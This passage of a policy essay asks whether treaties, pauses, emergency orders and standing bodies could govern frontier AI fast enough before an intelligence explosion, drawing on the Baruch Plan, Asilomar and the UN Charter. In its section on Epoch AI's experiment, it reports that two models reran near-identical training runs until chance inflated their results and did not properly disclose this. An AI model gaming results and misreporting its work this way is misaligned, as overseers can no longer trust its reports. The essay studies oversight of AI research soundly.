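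Each side's plan required the other to give up its advantage first. Baruch's would have begun with a survey of uranium supplies, which would have revealed how much the Soviet Union had while the United States kept its bombs. If, to use invented numbers, the plan had five stages, with the survey in the first and American disarmament in the last, and a 20 percent chance after each stage that a country would withdraw, the chance of reaching American disarmament would have been 41 percent (0.8⁴). The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium supplies in return for that chance. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have lost its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

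Negotiators who start from equal positions can usually trade matching steps, such as one inspection for another. Because only one side was armed, the two sides had no matching steps to trade.

The talks faced other obstacles besides the American lead. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin had launched a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko later felt certain that Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks had several reasons to fail, each sufficient on its own. The Soviet government would have seen inspections thorough enough to satisfy the Americans as an unacceptable risk. American officials wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe, and many expected their monopoly to last for years. It ended in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, much as the Franck Report had predicted.

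Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking could have saved the talks. They think very different circumstances might have, including equal nuclear and conventional military power, which would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find.

### What separates the cases

Five conditions might help to explain why some of these decisions came in time.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1975 | Embryo research, 1984 | UN Charter, 1945 | Atomic control, 1946 |
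|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Yes | Yes | Four main drafters | Yes |
| Visible activity | Partly | Partly, through licensing | Yes | No |
| Low commercial stakes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| A draft ready | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only after the bomb existed |
| No decisive lead | Yes | Yes | Shared by the drafters | No |

Having few actors was not enough, since only one country had the bomb in 1946 and very few others could hope to build one soon. Low commercial stakes were not enough either. The last two rows distinguish the atomic case more sharply, as does Soviet secrecy. But the atomic talks were also between two governments that were becoming enemies, whereas the biologists at Asilomar mostly trusted one another, so these four cases cannot separate the effect of a lead from the effect of hostility.

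The four cases also cannot show how often collective decisions succeed, though they are better evidence about how such decisions succeed or fail. Even if the cases were a random sample and three of them counted as successes, the true success rate could still plausibly lie anywhere from about 19 to 99 percent (an exact 95 percent confidence interval). They are not a random sample, because people remember the famous meetings and forget the technologies for which nobody convened one. Calling the UN Charter a success is also debatable, given how the veto hampered the UN during the Cold War.

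### How far the conditions hold for frontier AI

Frontier AI in 2026 has few leading actors, but a pause would usually need the agreement of executives and investors as well as researchers. The biologists who voted for containment at Asilomar could apply it in their own labs, while AI researchers who favor a pause usually work for people who may not. The group that would have to agree also includes open-weight developers a few months behind the frontrunners, so it is larger than it first appears.

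Inspectors could track AI chips much as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have tracked uranium, but AI research is harder to monitor. A clear limit is also harder to set for AI than for embryo research. The 14-day rule has meant the same thing since 1984, while a compute threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve. A limit on what a model may do, such as choosing the experiments for its own successor, would last longer but would be harder for outsiders to check.

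AI most clearly fails to meet the condition of low commercial stakes. In February 1975, the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* noted that the new techniques had no practical application yet. AI companies already sell their models around the world and are spending enormous sums on the next ones, so any limit that affects current products will meet strong resistance.

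Legislators could try to copy the embryo rule and prohibit something that nobody can do yet. That would cost companies less, but legislators would have little time to act. The 14-day limit was 2.3 to 2.8 times as long as embryos could then survive in the laboratory, and scientists took more than 30 years to reach it. If AI capability doubled every six months, developers would reach a limit set at the same multiple of current capability in seven to nine months. Legislators would have to write the rule for something well beyond the next generation of models.

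A draft is partly ready. MIRI's agreement has detailed articles, MacAskill has written a treaty for a joint project, and several bills are before Congress. Drafting for AI is further along than it was for atomic energy in August 1945. But most of the international drafts come from researchers, whereas Pasvolsky worked inside the State Department and sent drafts to a president who cared about the result. A triggered convention would go much faster if the governments likely to attend had already agreed on a starting text. They could also follow the model of the 1946 board and give a small group full access to the leading companies and two months to write a draft.

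Whoever writes that text will strongly influence the outcome. Judging by San Francisco, countries outside the drafting group may add subjects and safeguards but are unlikely to change the voting rules. Countries such as India, Brazil and Kenya would do better to join the drafting, or write a rival text together, than to wait for an invitation to the conference.

No country appears to have a decisive lead in AI yet. By Raschka's measure, China is about three months behind the United States, whereas in 1945 the United States was about four years ahead of the Soviet Union in developing the atomic bomb. Governments are therefore in a position more like 1944, when Bohr wanted talks to begin before anyone had a working bomb, than 1946, when only the United States had one.

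A decisive lead in AI could also be harder to negotiate away than the American nuclear monopoly was. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons bring much less strategic value once a country can retaliate after an attack. The Soviet Union could therefore protect itself without matching every American bomb. They see no comparable plateau for AI, so a country that fell far behind during an intelligence explosion might remain vulnerable however much its own systems improved.

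## Whether any of these mechanisms could act in time

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that makes timing hard to get right. While a technology is new, people can change its course easily but know too little about its effects to choose well. Once they understand the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Lead in petrol was one of Collingridge's examples. By the time the evidence of harm was strong, refineries and car engines depended on the additive.

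Both halves of the dilemma apply to frontier AI at once. Nobody knows whether mature AI will favor attackers or defenders, yet companies have already signed decades-long leases on data centers.

### The case for deciding late

A collective decision can come too early and lock in an error. If governments had adopted the MAGIC proposal in 2023, they would have given one facility a monopoly on advanced AI based on what people knew about GPT-4. By now its staff and member governments would have had three years to find reasons for keeping the monopoly. The delegates in San Francisco took a similar risk when they established the veto without knowing about the atomic bomb.

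People could leave some of these decisions to an aligned superintelligence, which should understand offense and defense far better than any panel does today, but not every decision can wait for one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that waiting makes sense for some problems but not all. Some problems will arrive before aligned superintelligence does. Others have solutions that are feasible only beforehand, such as an agreement to share power, which the eventual leader would have little reason to sign later.

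A better answer to the worry about errors is to make decisions that people can correct. Collingridge argued that people who must decide in ignorance should prefer options that are easy to reverse. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire unless legislators renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted constitutions to expire after 19 years unless renewed.

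A law's term could also depend on how much AI computing the world has done, so that it would come up for renewal sooner if AI accelerated. Suppose a law expires after 31 times as much AI computing as the world does in the law's first year. If AI computing doubles every year, the law lasts five years (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16). If AI computing quadruples every year, it lasts a little over three. The drawback is that companies that wanted the law gone could make it expire sooner by running more computers.

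Waiting has no such safeguard. The frontrunners go on making choices in the meantime, and those choices have no expiry date.

### How long the window might be

It will probably be too late for most of these decisions once an intelligence explosion is well under way, if not before. The speed of AI research is therefore the best available evidence of how much time is left.

The most direct measurement of AI acceleration comes from Anthropic, one of the frontrunners. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. That figure is uncertain. It could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the benchmark analysis,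 and it falls to 1.4 if other labs' models are included. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would imply. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Capability depends on both algorithms and computing power, so if software alone makes capability improve twice as fast, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. In a simple model where researchers' labor and computing power for experiments matter equally,

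pace of algorithmic progress ∝ labor^½ × computing^½

If computing stays on its old trend, making progress two to three times faster requires four to nine times as much effective labor. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten times, because researchers would use up the easy ideas sooner, and notes that Anthropic's staff report a speedup of about twelve times. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

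The equal weighting is a guess. If computing mattered twice as much as labor, the same progress would require 8 to 27 times as much labor, which also fits the staff's reports. Further gains in AI labor would then produce less progress, and the acceleration would compound more slowly.

Tests of AI working alone suggest that these mechanisms would have more time to act. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which two models each had 3,000 hours on AI chips to invent a new training method. The researchers compared the results with a recent human method that the models had never seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15 percent after the researchers allowed for how much its method slowed training. Anthropic's Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical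 training runs until random variation made their results look better, and neither properly disclosed this. Newer models that seemed to remember the human method did better but still fell short of it.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. It also warns that most benchmarks cover narrow tasks where success is easy to verify.

These results are compatible with METR's, because a company can double its pace using models that never finish a project alone, as long as people choose the ideas and check the work. Epoch AI's experiment is somewhat reassuring if an explosion requires full automation, but the explosion may already have started if partial automation is enough.

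Forecasts differ widely. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel compares AI research with mathematics, where models have solved famous problems by persisting and connecting distant ideas, but have shown little ability to pose deep new questions. Patel thinks this weakness will matter less in AI research, where companies mostly want better training recipes. But the models in Epoch AI's experiment tried to find such a recipe and failed.

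Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, interviewed two people who disagree about the odds of an intelligence explosion. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20 percent chance of one that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. During the conversation, Erdil put the chance at 10 to 20 percent over three years and gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI scenarios, puts the chance of an explosion above 50 percent. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is more worried about the next few months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes a summary of Christiano's view that, if nobody slows down, there is a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

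Recent experience is a reason to take the shorter estimates seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18.

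In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list in about 2054, but AI solved one in 2026. However, most forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by now. Some of the largest errors were in mathematics, where computers can check many of the answers, so these errors are weaker evidence about how soon AI will choose good research questions by itself.

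A one-year window is therefore a serious possibility, and three years seems reasonable to plan for. Ten years is plausible if Erdil is right. The window for particular choices may close sooner, with or without an explosion.

### Choices that had hardened by December 2026

Open weights, such as those of China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, cannot be recalled once released. Governments can still decide what happens to the next model and who may rent enough chips to run existing ones at scale. But they can no longer keep all of Kimi's capabilities under one authority.

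Any one company would put itself at a large disadvantage if it stopped using AI in its own research. Patel cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. A company that gave this up alone might lose most of its recent acceleration while its rivals kept theirs. The disadvantage would be much smaller if they all stopped together. On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged the industry to improve capabilities more slowly. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that he did so during METR's assessment, which found the company moving at about twice its earlier speed.

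Commitments to data centers are expensive to reverse but leave more room for a decision. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's count of planned spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese article on the same count, divides it into $1.3 trillion of future lease payments and $1.9 trillion of other purchases, not all of them for data centers. Meta alone has committed more than $800 billion, nearly half of it for data center leases that have not yet begun, with payments lasting up to 30 years. If the five companies' lease payments were spread evenly over 20 years, the companies would owe $65 billion during a one-year halt.

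A government could change what happens in the buildings without breaking these contracts. The same data center can run a hospital's software or train a superintelligence, so a rule about its use costs much less than closing it. But companies that owe decades of rent need revenue, and they will probably resist anything that delays a product. The location of the buildings is also hard to change. MacAskill's joint project would put half of its computing power outside the United States, which becomes more expensive with every large data center that companies build inside the country.

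Control over computing power is also becoming concentrated. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis told Patel (no relation) in an August interview that about a third of the computing power coming online in 2026 was for OpenAI and Anthropic. Regulators could still limit or redistribute it at moderate cost, but this will get harder as the companies sign longer contracts.

The oversight that the White House negotiated with six companies is the easiest of these choices to undo, because it is voluntary and new. Congress could replace it next year without much disruption. In a few years, auditors may have built businesses around its standards, and legislators may consider the matter settled.

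### Applying the time test

Suppose a frontrunner lets a model start choosing the experiments for its successor today, and people want to decide collectively whether this should continue. The table shows roughly how many months each mechanism would need to change the frontrunner's conduct, starting from the institutions that exist in December 2026. The time for convening therefore includes creating any body or legal power that does not exist yet.

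An asterisk marks an estimate with no direct precedent. The other figures come from the proposals or the closest precedent, so they are also rough.

| Mechanism | Notice | Convening | Deciding | Enforcing | Total | Shortest window it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure under SB 53 | 3 | None | None | None | No decision | None |
| One-month pause with a convention | 1* | 5* | 1 | 4 | 11* | 1 year |
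| Emergency order under a new US law | 3 | 18* | 0.5* | 0.5* | 22* | 3 years |
| Halt agreed by the US and China | 0 | 2 | 24* | 4 | 30* | 3 years |
| Citizens' assembly, then a law | 3 | 5 | 23 | 1* | 32* | 3 years |
| Testing before internal use, as in the SAFE draft | 0 | 30* | 2* | 1* | 33* | 3 years |
| Joint AGI project | 0 | 16 | 24 | 8 | 48 | 10 years |
| Framework convention with a safety protocol | 2 | 18* | 30 to 66 | 16 to 86 | 66 to 172* | 10 years, if quick |
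| UN panel and Global Dialogue | 2 | 7 | 4 | None | Nothing binding | None |

The figures for both American laws assume that Congress takes a year to pass them. The figure for the joint project is based on Intelsat's timetable, and the figure for the assembly is based on the French climate convention's. The convention took about five months to hold its first session and nine more to finish its proposals, which became law 14 months later.

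Two environmental cases give a range for how long a framework convention takes to lead to a protocol in force. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two and a half years after the convention on the ozone layer, and it took effect 16 months later. They adopted the Kyoto Protocol five and a half years after the climate convention, and it took effect more than seven years later.

Only the one-month pause fits a one-year window, with a month to spare. Even that assumes the president is willing to commit almost immediately and governments ratify the results as quickly as they ratified the UN Charter. If either assumption fails, the treaties would probably miss the window, though the pause could still start in time and might be extended.

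Four mechanisms fit a three-year window, most of them narrowly. Erdil's figures imply a 10 to 20 percent chance that an explosion would come before the SAFE draft's testing was working, and Kokotajlo's imply a chance of more than half. Those odds are good enough to justify starting work on the testing now, but relying on it alone would be unwise.

The notice column may also be too optimistic. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research are getting harder to measure as those abilities improve. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* warns that automated AI research could outpace efforts to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards. Access alone may not solve the problem for the public. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative,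 to avoid helping other developers, so officials would need to see the full version.

Informal arrangements, such as the White House accord and the pause in cryptography research, are much quicker. Legislators who want to replace them with something more representative will have to do most of the slow work beforehand, because passing the law and preparing to apply it take up more than 80 percent of the time in both American rows of the table.

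### What would make decisions faster

A standing body could convene within a few days, though its own rules may still slow it down. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on a COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. One possible reason is that the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. An AI regulator could decide faster without that requirement, but fewer outsiders would have time to prepare objections.

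Drafting treaties and orders in advance mainly shortens the time needed to decide. But the drafters then settle much of the outcome before anyone else takes part, as the four powers did before the San Francisco conference. A draft can also go out of date, so someone would have to revise its technical definitions at least once a year.

Commitments that take effect automatically save even more time, but they make false alarms more damaging. Suppose a monthly test has a 2 percent chance of wrongly indicating that AI has crossed a threshold. Over three years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 52 percent (1 − 0.98³⁶). Requiring two positive results in a row would reduce this to about 1.4 percent, if the errors are independent, but it would also delay the response to a real crossing by a month. That delay may be acceptable at today's pace, but if capability doubled every week, it would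 allow about four doublings.

Somebody also has to decide whether the condition holds. One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is met when AI doubles the company's pace of progress, compared with its best sustained pace before AI contributed much. In the documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, after reading METR's report, thinks the company probably already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

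A law that relied on such a threshold would need to name an independent referee. Otherwise the company could delay its obligations by disputing the measurement.

Emergency powers speed up both decisions and enforcement, but they give one official a great deal of discretion and increase the risk of a bad decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a century of change compressed into a decade, in which the Cuban missile crisis lasts only 31 hours. They cite Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations and believed that a decision forced within 24 hours would probably have been much riskier. An emergency order should therefore do as little as possible beyond preserving the options. A 45-day hold on one model does this reasonably well, but an order to hand the model to the military does not.

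AI could help with the deliberation itself by translating a draft overnight, finding clauses that contradict one another, and explaining to each delegation how a proposal would affect its country. But the best models come from companies with a stake in the outcome, and delegations that all used the same model would share its errors. People would have to check its work, particularly since both models in Epoch AI's experiment inflated their own results. Delegates would still need time to read, argue and consult their governments.

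### A possible sequence and its missing link

The mechanisms would work better together than separately. Suppose Congress has created a reporting duty and an emergency power, the United States has promised to hold a convention, and a standing assembly and a draft treaty are ready. A company then reports that in a week it will let a new model run its AI research.

Government evaluators begin testing the model on day 0, before the company uses it. On day 14 they conclude that it could greatly accelerate AI research with almost no human direction and refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce. On day 17 the Secretary issues a 45-day provisional order. The president starts the promised pause for the other American frontrunners, and officials inform Beijing through the incident channel.

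Delegates meet from day 20 to day 50. The standing assembly reports on day 37, which gives the delegates 13 days to use its conclusions about who should control such systems. The provisional order expires on day 62, and a final order could extend the hold to day 152. If ratification took as long as it did for the UN Charter, the treaty would take effect on day 170, leaving 18 days without a rule. Governments could cover those days by applying the most urgent articles provisionally, or the Secretary could make a new finding.

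This schedule could still fail. Delegates might not agree, or China might refuse to let anyone verify that it had paused. The Secretary might also conclude that faster AI research is not an "imminent catastrophic risk", the standard in the July FRONTIER Act. To prevent that, the law would need to name accelerated AI research as a separate ground for a short hold.

Parts of this sequence already exist. California and the EU collect reports, the United States and China have agreed to set up an incident channel, and researchers have written draft treaties. But no US official yet has clear statutory authority to stop a frontrunner from using a model internally when a worrying report arrives. The EU can restrict or withdraw a model, but that power is of limited use if the company never puts the model on the European market. China's government could probably stop a Chinese lab, but it has published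 no trigger that would commit it to do so. Where officials lack this authority, a company could keep using the model while delegates negotiate, and the default might become hard to change before they finish.

Congress could create the missing power in a short statute and leave the rest of AI policy, including licensing and liability, for later. The statute could require a week's notice before a very capable model begins doing AI research, allow evaluators to test the model, and authorize a 45-day hold subject to court review. An expiry date would also make a mistaken statute far easier to correct than a mistaken worldwide halt or joint AGI project.
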